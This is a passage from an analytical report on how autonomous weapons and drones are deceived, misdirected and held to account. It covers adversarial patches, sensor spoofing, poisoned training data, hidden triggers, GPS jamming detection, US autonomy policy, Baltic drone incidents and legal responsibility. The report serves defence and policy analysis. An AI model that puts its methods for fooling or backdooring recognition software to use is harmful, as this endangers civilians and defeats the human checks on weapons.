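Other methods, such as PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), do defend against patches. PatchCleanser hides one part of the picture after another and compares the answers. For 62 per cent of the same kind of photographs, its answer was correct and guaranteed to stay correct against any single square patch covering up to 2 per cent of the picture. But a patch 1.2 metres wide covers about 19 per cent of a car's outline from above, so it is far over that limit if the software zooms in on the car before classifying it.

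Another defence is to require sensors of different kinds to agree. Suppose a camera and a thermal sensor each mistake a decoy for a target 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both then make the mistake only 1 per cent of the time. But if each recognises a real target 90 per cent of the time, both recognise it only 81 per cent of the time, so the weapon misses more real targets. The errors may not be independent, because a good decoy can have the right shape and also give off heat. A second sensor helps most against deceptions that exploit a peculiarity of one sensor or network, and least against a convincing physical copy.

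### Orders and software

Cryptography protects orders better than any available method protects target recognition. Encryption hides what an order contains, and authentication proves who sent it. To authenticate an order, the sender calculates a code from the order and a secret key. The weapon repeats the calculation and ignores the order if the results differ. A random guess at a 128-bit code succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. Numbering the orders also stops the weapon from obeying the same one twice.

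The weak points are therefore the keys and the people and computers that hold them. If each weapon has its own key, an enemy who captures one drone does not gain control of the rest. Bor also recommends that operators have to give more than one proof of identity, and that networks adopt zero trust, which means no user or device gets access automatically, even from inside the network. These measures are particularly important for drones in mesh networks.

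Software can carry a similar proof. The manufacturer signs an update with a private key, and the weapon installs it only if the signature is valid. This should stop an outsider's false update, but not malicious code that an intruder inserts before the manufacturer signs. Hackers did this to SolarWinds, an American software company, in an attack discovered in 2020, and thousands of its customers installed the validly signed update. There is no public account of whether the false update at Quantum Systems was signed. The customers' inspectors found it anyway, which is a good reason to keep inspecting signed software.

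Checks on suppliers have to begin earlier still, because a component may arrive with a hidden flaw. If someone has corrupted a recogniser's training data, a risk that Bor also describes, the signature on the finished network will still be valid. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (2026) orders American agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable military AI or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also tells them to adapt commercial and open-source AI, which makes the origins of the training data harder to trace.

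### Limiting the damage

Even a thoroughly deceived weapon can do less harm if it has a short time to act. A limit on area fails when the weapon's position is wrong, but a limit on time needs only a clock. It also limits distance:

greatest distance travelled = top speed × time allowed

Without a tailwind, a loitering munition that flies at 50 metres per second and shuts down after ten minutes can travel no more than 30 kilometres from its starting point, whatever position its receiver calculates. But a time limit offers little protection to countries along the route of a drone that needs five hours to reach its target.

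Other responses depend on the weapon detecting that something is wrong, and detectors make mistakes. Kriezis and colleagues explain that buildings, reflections and disturbances in the upper atmosphere can weaken satellite signals in ways that look like jamming. A receiver they kept outdoors measured less power on warm days than on cool nights, so they had to correct for temperature. They developed their detector from inexpensive receivers and tested it with data from Jammertest, a Norwegian exercise that provides controlled interference in realistic conditions. They also note that there is no agreed threshold for calling something jamming. A low threshold catches more interference but also raises more false alarms.

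The rarer interference is, the more likely an alarm is to be false. Suppose 1 flight in 100 is spoofed, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those cases but raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of normal flights. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 flights.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not spoofed | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

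Only 95 of the 293 alarms, about a third, are real. Normal flights are so much more common than spoofed ones that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. If half of all flights were spoofed, as might happen near a heavily defended city, 98 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real. A weapon should therefore give more weight to alarms in places where interference is common, and it could carry a map of those places.

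A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per flight is also harder to achieve than it sounds. A detector that checks the signal once a second makes 18,000 checks on a five-hour flight. If the checks were independent, meeting that rate would mean no more than one false alarm in about 900,000 checks.

Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms. If both had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently, about 96 per cent of their joint alarms would be real, but they would miss about ten spoofed flights instead of five. Detectors that share an antenna are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

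### What should a weapon do on an alarm?

For a drone flying to fixed coordinates, the least disruptive response to an alarm is to stop using satellite fixes and continue on its other navigation. If the alarm is false, the drone navigates less accurately for a while, which is acceptable when two alarms in three are false. Turning back would be more cautious, though in the example it would waste 198 of the 9,900 normal flights. An army could accept that in training, but in a war, turning back would let the enemy stop an attack by setting off the alarms.

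Continuing becomes more dangerous as the drone's position becomes less certain, especially if its software can choose a target at the end. A possible rule is to attack only if

distance to the nearest place it must not hit > *k* × uncertainty in its own position

This rule might have protected the depot at Rēzekne, unlike a simple ban on attacks outside Russia, if the drones had detected that they had lost their position fixes and tracked how far off their estimated position could be. A slow drone that could be 90 kilometres off course after five hours of crosswind would then have held its fire.

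The rule would make Latvia and Estonia safer, but Ukraine would lose strikes that might have succeeded. The Russian port of Ust-Luga is only about 45 kilometres from the Auvere power plant in Estonia, so a drone whose position is uncertain by 90 kilometres would have to hold its fire over the port as well. A drone that holds its fire also has to come down somewhere with its warhead. And the rule doesn't work against spoofing that the drone fails to detect, because its estimated error would remain small.

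An air-defence battery that holds fire may spare a misidentified aircraft, but it may also let a real missile through to the people it protects. Its designers have to decide in advance which mistake is worse for each kind of threat. A crew that knows friendly aircraft are overhead should be able to override that choice.

The obvious answer in either case is to ask a person, but that requires a working link, enough time, and information that doesn't come from the sensor in doubt. Suppose an adversary deceives the sensors in 10 of every 1,000 attacks. If an operator with a separate view of the target notices eight of these deceptions, two wrongful attacks remain. If the operator sees only the weapon's own display and notices one, nine remain, only one fewer than with no operator.

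### American policy and testing

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, already requires several of these defences. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Testing must show that it works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

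Senior officials review autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need, and neither applies to early research. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists weapons that are exempt from senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot, which does this kind of work, killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing, but people outside the programme have one less chance to ask about a false track.

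Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, even though the agency has been actively involved in using armed drones. Outsiders can't check how the rules work within the Pentagon. In 2023, officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

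The policy is now changing. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and revised it more than ten years later, in 2023. The White House memorandum ordered another update by 3 September and a review every year after that. The government had not published the update by late September, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua summary of Washington Post reporting. No later version seems to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide, though it may no longer describe what the Pentagon does.

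The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for robust AI, which it defines as AI that can keep performing even outside its intended conditions. That is a demanding standard for a recogniser. Tan also reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards from a United Nations text in September, including requirements that autonomous weapons work predictably and reliably. The removal doesn't change American testing rules, but it suggests that the administration does not want to be bound by such requirements abroad.

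Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned the defence secretary in June that a hasty update could make weapons easier to manipulate. He was concerned that an adversary might make an American weapon kill allied civilians so that the host country would restrict or close American bases, and he asked whether the Pentagon had studied this. His letter offers no evidence that any country has such a plan, but the motive is believable, and it would give an adversary reason to put great effort into triggering a single strike.

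The definition of a weapon also has a gap. An adversary who deceives the software that recommends targets to human commanders may not need to deceive the weapon itself. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat this whole chain of software as a weapon system, which would presumably bring it under the same reviews.

In the United States, DARPA ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception from 2020 to 2024, which produced defences against attacks on AI and public tools for testing those defences. It followed this in 2025 with SABER, which was to build a team of specialists who attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. The shift to operational conditions is useful because many effects that look strong in the laboratory have failed outdoors. SABER does not appear to have published any results.

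The 2026 memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and for standard testing methods by early October 2026. Congress had already told the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models, according to LawAI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI, a gap that both efforts could fill.

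In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require autonomous weapons to have a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe manual control, and records of how they selected their targets. A central register would collect failures and near misses. Such records could have settled much of the uncertainty about Rēzekne. The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work against adaptive opponents, but the Pentagon's budget request for this year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

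Testing has limits even with a full budget. If a weapon passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that result is about

3 ÷ *n*

so ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 perfect trials. That calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. An opponent looks for the conditions in which the weapon fails, and those may not have been among the 3,000. A small team that spends a month trying to fool the weapon may find more than thousands of routine tests, but it can't prove that there is nothing left to find.

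### Does autonomy raise the risk?

The argument that it does has four premises:

- Autonomous weapons depend more on their sensors than weapons with pilots do.
- Adversaries can deceive those sensors.
- No person checks the weapon's decisions in time to correct them.
- Identical weapons share the same flaws, so one deception can work against many of them.

A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link as well as a camera, and an adversary can jam the link or perhaps seize it. Onboard navigation and recognition reduce the drone's dependence on that link. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar roughly estimated that autonomous navigation in the final approach had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. These figures reflect resistance to jamming more than resistance to deception, but the improvement is large enough to explain why both armies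 want the technology. In most of these drones, a person still selects the target. Autonomy of this kind replaces dependence on satellites and radio links with dependence on cameras, which present evidence suggests are harder to interfere with from a distance.

Sensors can be deceived, but so can people. Wooden rocket launchers fooled Russian drone crews, and decoy aircraft fooled Syrian crews. Recognition software doesn't panic or get tired, and it might detect a temperature or a dimension that a gunner would miss. But its mistakes are harder to foresee. Commanders can foresee that a person might take a dummy tank for a real one, whereas nobody at DARPA seems to have expected a cardboard box to hide two Marines from the software. Unexpected mistakes are more dangerous in a weapon because its owners have not planned for them.

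The lack of a timely human check is a stronger point, although that check is easy to overrate. The yacht's crew trusted their chart display and the Patriot crew trusted their system, so replacing people in their position with software might not make things much worse. Replacing the helicopter's safety pilot would make things much worse, because the pilot had information the autopilot lacked. Autonomy therefore adds the most risk where it removes someone with an independent view of the target. A drone pilot who sees a hospital on the screen fits that description better than an operator who approves tracks on a radar display.

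Shared flaws are the most serious of the four problems. In one hypothetical force of 100 weapons, each weapon has a 2 per cent chance of attacking the wrong thing during an operation, independently of the others. In a second force, all 100 weapons have the same flaw, and there is a 2 per cent chance of what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which the conditions of the operation trigger the flaw in every weapon.

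| | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful attacks per operation | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of none | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of 10 or more | About 1 in 30,000 | 2% |
| Chance of 100 | Practically zero | 2% |

The averages are the same, so a report that gave only the average error rate would not distinguish the two forces. Most real forces would fall somewhere between them. If *p* is each weapon's chance of error and ρ is the correlation between any two weapons' errors, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, the variance of the number of errors among *n* weapons is

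*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation, or typical spread around the average, is 1.4 weapons when the correlation ρ is 0 and 14 when it is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 4.6, more than three times its value when ρ is 0.

Shared flaws are also harder to discover. In the force with independent errors, the chance of seeing at least one in the first operation is 87 per cent, so its owners would soon know they had a problem. The force with the shared flaw has a 36 per cent chance of completing 50 operations without a single error:

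0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Its record would look perfect. An adversary who found the flaw first could create the conditions that expose it on a day they chose, rather than wait for the 2 per cent of cases in which those conditions occur.

People share flaws too. The Patriot crews had the same training and displays, and a whole army can believe the same false report. But human crews differ in experience and temperament, and a crew that hears about another's mistake over the radio can stop firing within minutes. Software has a different advantage. Engineers can correct a flaw in every weapon, whereas retraining thousands of soldiers takes months, but the engineers must find the flaw in time and still be able to reach the weapons. Buying a variety of weapons would also help, though it would be more expensive and make maintenance harder.

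Current plans seem to favour large numbers of similar weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to rapidly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The easiest way to make weapons cheap and numerous is to make them alike, although nothing in that mission rules out using a variety of software.

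Whether autonomy is a defence therefore depends on what it replaces. A drone that navigates by itself to a target a person has chosen is harder to jam or take over than one that needs satellites and a pilot, and it can hit only a limited range of targets if something goes wrong. If the software also chooses the target, a navigation error that would otherwise have ended in a field can lead to an attack on another country's fuel depot. Ukraine may have accepted that risk knowingly, since its drones need to get through Russian jamming and most of them do not stray, but Latvia had no say in the decision.

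## Who redirected the weapon, and who is responsible

A government that finds a foreign drone in one of its fields wants to know whom to blame. To find out, it has to answer four questions:

- Whose weapon was it?
- If there was interference, where did it come from?
- Did the interference cause the weapon to leave its course?
- Did anyone intend the result?

Investigators may identify a drone without learning who was responsible for where it went, as happened in Estonia after one fell in Tartu County in August 2025. It was the first foreign drone found on Estonian territory. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified* summarises the inquiry from reports by Estonia's public broadcaster. The Internal Security Service had wreckage with traces of explosive, and residents supplied recordings of the drone's flight and the blast. The evidence pointed to a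 Ukrainian drone that had probably entered Latvia from Russian airspace and flown straight on into Estonia. Nothing suggested that Estonia was the target. But the investigators could not establish the exact route, or whose actions had brought the drone there. Prosecutors closed the case in December 2025 because the next step was to request legal assistance from Russia, and that channel no longer worked.

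### Which evidence answers which question

Wreckage is the best guide to whose weapon it was, because investigators can compare the airframe, engine and serial numbers with known models and the owner's records. The Latvian National Armed Forces identified the drone that exploded near Krāslava on 25 March 2026 as Ukrainian the same day (*A drone that crashed in Latvia has been identified*, 2026). Their follow-up notice, *Work at the site of the crashed drone in Latvia*, adds that the drone flew in from Russia and that Russian electronic warfare can change the course of Ukrainian drones. The remark about electronic warfare describes a general capability and does not establish that Russia diverted this drone.

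Identification by eye is less reliable. In March, a Finnish fighter pilot inspected a drone in flight and took it for a Liutyi, a Ukrainian strike drone. Investigators later confirmed that it was a Chaika, a Ukrainian decoy with a very similar outline, according to Militarnyi's *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones* (2026). Both models are Ukrainian, so the mistake did not affect the question of origin, but confusing two countries' drones would.

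Direction finding can show where interference came from. A station with suitable antennas measures the bearing of a signal, and the bearings from two stations cross at the transmitter. The error in the location grows with distance. With a bearing error of 1 degree, a transmitter 150 kilometres away could be 2.6 kilometres to either side of the measured line. That is usually precise enough to identify the country, unless the transmitter is close to a border, but not the building.

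Investigators can more easily obtain the positions that aircraft and ships broadcast but, as in the Strait of Hormuz, can't use them to locate the transmitter. Ivo Müürsepp of Tallinn University of Technology describes Russian jamming as a network of small transmitters, reportedly on structures such as mobile phone masts, each with a range of about 25 kilometres. Such a network disrupts a large area with no obvious centre, so investigators might know that the jamming came from Russia but not which unit was responsible.

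Investigators can judge whether the interference caused the deviation largely by timing. A radar track can show when a drone turned, and a recording of the radio spectrum can show when the interference began. The drone's log, if it survives, is better evidence because it can show that the receiver lost its position or accepted a false one just before the turn. It can also reveal a faulty compass or a wrongly programmed route. Without the log, a match in time may be a coincidence. If Russia jammed on nine out of ten nights when Ukraine attacked nearby ports, a drone that strayed because of a broken compass would still stray on a jammed night nine times out of ten.

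Radar may not supply a track at all. On 18 October, after a report of a noise like an explosion in Liepna parish in north-eastern Latvia, the armed forces reviewed their surveillance data and found signs of a possible unidentified object. They searched for two days and stopped because they could not confirm that anything had fallen. A drone was found in the same parish on 24 October, possibly six days after it came down, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Alūksnes novadā atrasts bezpilota lidaparāts*.

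Direct evidence of intent would be in orders and conversations, which the other side keeps secret, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. For example, if the operators kept jamming after they learned of its effects, that would prove they knew the risk but not that they wanted to cause those effects, and the law treats the two differently.

### What the inquiries established

The evidence in the Auvere case seemed stronger in March than in October. Soon after the drone hit the power plant's chimney, the head of the Internal Security Service said a first look at the wreckage indicated Ukrainian origin, according to Estonian World's *A drone from Russian airspace strikes the chimney*. ERR News' *EDF commander* reports that the air force commander, Riivo Valge, thought a stray Ukrainian drone had most likely hit the chimney "completely by chance".

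Investigators then consulted Ukrainian experts and commissioned a technical examination, but could not confirm the first impression. When the prosecutor's office closed the case in October, it found no grounds to believe that the strike was a deliberate attack on Estonia, according to Daily Baltic. It may reopen the case if new evidence appears. Because the prosecutors did not know whose drone it was, their finding does not prove that the strike was an accident, although an accident remains by far the most likely explanation.

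Finland's police and border guard announced in September that four drones found in the country in March and April were Ukrainian and had all carried explosives. They found that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course (Lehto, 2026, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). This is the clearest official finding of cause in any of the Baltic and Finnish cases, and it fits how wind carries a drone that has no position fixes. However, the statement that Lehto quotes does not name the source of the jamming, though Russia is by far the most likely source. The agencies also said that the drones had not been aimed at Finland, which describes Ukraine's intentions but not those of whoever operated the jammers.

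In November the Latvian armed forces had to identify two drones without any wreckage. The first crossed eastern Latvia on the evening of 1 November and left for Russia. The forces concluded that it was most likely a Russian Geran attack drone after analysing data from their sensors and an interceptor drone and consulting Ukraine. They could not tell whether it was armed. On the night before 3 November, interceptors saw a second drone that looked like models Ukraine uses, but the forces said they could not yet confirm its type or origin (nra.lv's *NBS atklāj, kādu valstu droni "viesojās" Latvijā*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Latvia Says One Drone Was Likely Russian, Another Likely Ukrainian* (2026) presents the two identifications as equally firm. The Russian one rests on more evidence, partly because Ukraine could say whether the drone was one of its own. The Ukrainian one rested on appearance, which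 had already misled the Finnish pilot.

Investigators can know whose weapons they have and still be unable to name a suspect. In Poland's largest case, military prosecutors closed their inquiry into the 30 or so Russian drones that entered the country on 10 September 2025 because they had not identified the perpetrator. Some of the drones contained Polish SIM cards, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026), so the origin of one component is weak evidence of where a weapon came from.

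| Case | Whose weapon? | Source of interference? | Did it cause the deviation? | Was the result intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tartu County, August 2025 | Ukrainian, on the evidence | Not established | Not established | No sign that Estonia was a target |
| Auvere, March 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | No grounds to think so |
| Krāslava, March 2026 | Ukrainian | Russia mentioned in general terms | Suggested, not shown | No finding |
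| Finland, March and April 2026 | Ukrainian | Jamming in the Gulf of Finland, nobody named | Yes, with the weather | Ukraine was not aiming at Finland; no finding on the jammers |
| Latvia, 1 November 2026 | Most likely Russian | No finding | No finding | No finding |

### The jamming that may not have happened

Sometimes it is unclear whether there was any interference. On 31 August 2025 an aircraft carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, landed safely at Plovdiv in Bulgaria. The next day a spokesperson said that GPS jamming had hit the plane in a suspected Russian operation (McNeil 2025, *Russia suspected of jamming navigation on European Commission president’s plane, official says*). Some reports said the pilots used paper maps to land, but the Bulgarian authorities said the pilots used the airport's radio landing system.

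The aircraft's broadcasts soon cast doubt on the claim. Airliners transmit a rating of the quality of their position data, which normally falls when a receiver loses satellites. Euronews (2025) reported that the tracking service Flightradar24 found this aircraft had transmitted good ratings from take-off to landing. *Ursula's paper trail* (Meduza, 2025) noted that GPSJAM, which maps interference from the same kind of data, showed none over Plovdiv that day.

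Flightradar24 also described GPS interference on the aircraft's previous flight, a day earlier, from Helsinki to Warsaw by way of an Estonian air base. Since the data showed that interference, sustained jamming over Bulgaria would probably have appeared in them too, though a brief disturbance might not have.

Bulgaria's prime minister, Rosen Zhelyazkov, first told parliament there was no evidence of prolonged interference around the airport. He later said that ground instruments had detected none but that onboard devices might still have experienced it, and he ordered an investigation (Euronews, 2025). The onboard records that could show whether it occurred do not appear to be public. On the available evidence, sustained jamming is unlikely and Russian responsibility for it is unproven, although Russia jams aircraft elsewhere in the region.

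The objects that closed Copenhagen Airport in September 2025 present a similar problem. Many people saw the closure as a possible attack, but after nine months Danish police had found no evidence proving that the objects were drones (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*). The objects may still have been drones, but it makes little sense to ask who sent them until someone shows that they were.

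### Could Russia stage a Ukrainian attack?

An adversary might also want investigators to blame the wrong party. Bajarūnas's *A Possible Russian False-Flag Drone Operation in the Baltic States* (Konrad Adenauer Foundation) discusses a warning from Lithuanian intelligence that Russia is considering attacks on infrastructure with captured, repaired or copied Ukrainian drones. Ukrainian parts in the wreckage would let Moscow deny involvement and claim that Ukraine had lost control of a drone or deliberately attacked a NATO country.

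Bajarūnas, a Lithuanian ambassador, considers such an operation plausible but not imminent. Russia has the drones, and it would gain if Baltic voters turned against Ukraine. But Lithuania's defence minister said there was no evidence that Moscow had made a final decision or chosen a target or date. Bajarūnas describes a deliberate strike using a rebuilt or copied drone, reprogrammed before launch to avoid the difficulty of steering one in flight.

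An obvious objection is that the numbers on the parts would give Russia away. Part numbers alone might not, because they identify a model of component, and many components are on sale around the world. Serial numbers are more useful, since they identify a single item that Ukraine may have recorded as launched and lost months earlier. The difference shows up in how far each kind of evidence should change an investigator's mind:

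odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if staged ÷ chance of the evidence if stray)

Suppose the odds that a drone is part of a staged attack, rather than a genuine stray, start at 1 to 50. Ukrainian parts are almost certain to turn up in either case, so finding them does not change the odds. Now suppose half of all staged drones would carry a serial number that Ukraine had listed as lost over Russia, but record-keeping errors would produce such a match for only one genuine stray in a thousand. A match is then 500 times as likely for a staged drone as for a stray, so finding one moves the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of a staged attack.

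The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the objection holds when a serial number survives. At Auvere, too little of the drone survived to establish even its origin. Ukraine holds the records and would benefit from a finding that Russia had staged the attack, so its allies would want to see the launch logs for themselves. Checking also takes time. Bajarūnas expects Russia would try to exploit the first hours of uncertainty, and a correct finding a week later might not undo the damage.

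### Is the jamming state responsible?

Governments have to respond before they have answered all four questions, so they need to know which answers the law requires. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* examines the incidents of March and May 2026, assuming that Russian electronic warfare sent the drones into the Baltic states. It compares the legal position if Russia intended this with the position if it did not.

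A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Armed forces are an organ of the state, so what a Russian jamming unit does counts as Russia's own act. Ukraine's ownership of the drones does not affect Russia's responsibility. Intent matters only if the rule at issue requires it.

Just Security rejects three excuses Russia might offer. A state can plead *force majeure* when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation, but not when its own conduct helped cause the situation, as Russia's jamming did. It can plead necessity when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. That excuse fails if the breach seriously harms another state's essential interests or if the state contributed to the danger, as Russia did by invading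 Ukraine. Self-defence fails because Ukraine's strikes are themselves lawful self-defence, and the UN Charter gives no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence.

According to the analysis, Russia violated Latvia's sovereignty if Russian interference sent the drones there, even if Russia wanted them to crash in a Russian forest. Every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over its airspace, and a violation of sovereignty requires no intent.

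The ban on the use of force is less clear-cut. Just Security considers the damage at Rēzekne and Auvere serious enough to count as force. It leans towards the view that an armed drone's entry could count even without damage, but accepts that the opposite view is reasonable. The harder question is whether the state must have intended the harm. The Charter prohibits force "against" another state, which some lawyers read as covering accidental harm and others as requiring a purpose. Just Security reads it as requiring a purpose, partly because states have not generally treated stray missiles and navigation errors as uses of force. But it would make an exception for a state that knew, or should have known, that its jamming was likely to send armed drones into a neighbour, and that took no precautions and gave no warning.

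Neutrality law protects the territory of states outside a war. Deliberately diverting weapons into the Baltic states would plainly violate it, while unforeseeable effects would not. When effects are foreseeable but unintended, lawyers balance the warring state's need to fight effectively against the neutral state's right to stay unharmed. Just Security considers this a close case but decides against Russia, reasoning that after the March incidents Russian operators must have known the risk by May.

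| Rule | If Russia meant to divert the drones | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Violated | Violated |
| Ban on the use of force | Violated where there was damage; arguably also by armed entry alone | Probably not, unless Russia disregarded a foreseeable risk |
| Neutrality | Violated | Violated, because the risk was foreseeable |
| Start of an armed conflict with the affected state | Yes, if Russia aimed to cause harm and did | Probably not |

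Under the International Court of Justice's reading, even the damaging strikes fall short of an "armed attack", the threshold for a right of self-defence. The United States, however, treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. A state whose attacker stays below the threshold can still shoot down drones over its own territory and take non-violent countermeasures. These are normally unlawful steps meant to make the other state stop and pay for the damage.

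Onboard AI complicates the causal chain but does not break it. If recognition software chose the tanks at Rēzekne, Russia might reply that the software was Ukraine's and that nobody in Russia could have predicted the choice. According to Just Security, this is irrelevant to sovereignty, because the rule requires neither intent nor foresight, and it is enough that the jamming remained a significant cause of the drone's entry into Latvia. Russia's argument is stronger under neutrality law, where foreseeability matters, because Russian operators may have expected drones to fall in Latvia but not to search for fuel tanks there.

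The analysis is weakest on the facts. Just Security calls the violation of sovereignty "irrefutable", but that holds only if Russian interference caused the incursions. Finland has since found that interference caused the incursions by the four drones that entered its territory, but it did not name Russia. Estonia has made no such finding, and its prosecutors could not say whose drone hit Auvere. International courts, however, apply different standards of proof from criminal prosecutors. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, over mines that had struck two British warships off Albania, the International Court of Justice allowed more use of inference where another state controlled the territory that held the evidence. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. A Baltic government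 could similarly argue that Russia knew where its jamming was sending drones and gave no warning.

Ukraine's responsibility gets little attention. Its armed forces launched the drones, so by the reasoning used to condemn Russia, Ukraine would also have violated its neighbours' sovereignty, though unintentionally. Ukraine has a better claim to *force majeure* than Russia, since it did not cause the jamming. But a state cannot use that excuse if it has accepted the risk of the event, and after dozens of incursions Ukraine can hardly call another one unforeseen. Two states can be responsible for the same damage, but the Baltic governments have political reasons to blame only Russia, which started the war.

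### Who attacks when a weapon has been misled?

State responsibility determines which country has to answer for the damage. Separately, the law of armed conflict places most of the duties that protect civilians on whoever carries out an attack. An attacker has to check that the target is military, refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible steps to reduce that harm. If each side can say that the other was the attacker, both may neglect these duties.

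Responsibility is easy to assign when a hijacker takes complete control of a weapon. The hijacker is then using the weapon and takes on the attacker's duties, as Kwik (2024) explains in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, published in the Red Cross's law journal. He cites the *Oslo Manual* (2020), a non-binding statement of the law by a group of experts. Under the manual, a person who seizes control of a weapon is responsible according to the degree and duration of that control, but it may be impossible to hold either side responsible while the two are still contesting control.

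A misleading pattern is harder to classify, because the weapon stays under its owner's control and only its interpretation of the scene changes. Kwik imagines a pattern that makes a weapon misidentify handbags as rifles near a busy market, drawing its fire away from soldiers and towards shoppers. Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful, and when a trick makes a bomb miss, the side that dropped it is still the attacker. But the person who placed this pattern has in effect decided that the weapon will fire on civilians.

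| What the adversary does | Who has the attacker's duties, in the *Oslo Manual* | In Kwik's view |
|---|---|---|
| Seizes the weapon and uses it | The adversary | The adversary |
| Makes it fire at targets the adversary chose | The adversary | The adversary |
| Intends it to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately | The adversary | The adversary |
| Can foresee that it will fire indiscriminately, but does not intend this | The owner, though the adversary may breach a duty of care | The adversary |

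The disagreement in the last row matters most in practice, because an army that deceives a weapon usually wants it to miss. Kwik argues that the weapon's owner often cannot notice the pattern before it takes effect, so only the adversary is in a position to consider the civilians nearby. The legal scholar William Boothby, by contrast, compares some countermeasures to a parry in fencing, reasoning that someone who turns a blow aside without choosing where it lands has not made an attack of their own. Kwik largely accepts this where the consequences are too uncertain to predict.

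His test therefore depends on how much the adversary could foresee. A drone that dives on a dummy fuel tank is unlikely to hurt anyone if the dummy is in an empty field, but likely to if it is beside a block of flats. Corrupting a weapon's training data months before anyone uses the weapon will usually be too remote to count as an attack, because the adversary can't know where the weapon will be. A hidden trigger that the adversary can set off at a chosen moment is much more likely to count. Hiding soldiers from a weapon's software normally isn't an attack, since it reduces the violence the weapon does.

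However, hiding soldiers by pretending that they have protected status in order to deceive an enemy may be perfidy, which the law prohibits. Kwik thinks it isn't perfidy to use a pattern that makes the software label soldiers as medical staff, because the law protects human trust and machines don't trust. That seems too generous. If an army's weapons shot at real medics after too many such tricks, the army would find it hard to explain why deceiving a machine is different from deceiving a person.

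An enemy's interference does not release the weapon's owner from its duties to monitor the weapon, intervene if it becomes dangerous to civilians, and make it reasonably resistant to deception. The owner is responsible only for deceptions it could have foreseen and identified. Both sides can therefore be at fault for the same strike.

Kwik writes about patterns and training data, not satellite navigation. If his test also applied to jamming, a unit that could foresee its jamming would send an armed drone into a town would have to weigh the harm to the people there. Boothby's parry would support the opposite conclusion, and Just Security treats jamming against incoming drones as lawful defence. Someone protecting a refinery is unlikely to leave the jammer off because of a risk to a town across the border, so for jamming, a prompt warning to the neighbouring country is probably a more realistic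 demand.

### The talks in Geneva and the rules on interference

Diplomats have said little about the party that interferes with a weapon. In 2019 the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or buy such weapons should consider safeguards against "hacking or data spoofing". Kwik cites this principle to support the owner's duty to make weapons resilient. The principles are not binding, and this one places no duty on whoever does the hacking or spoofing.

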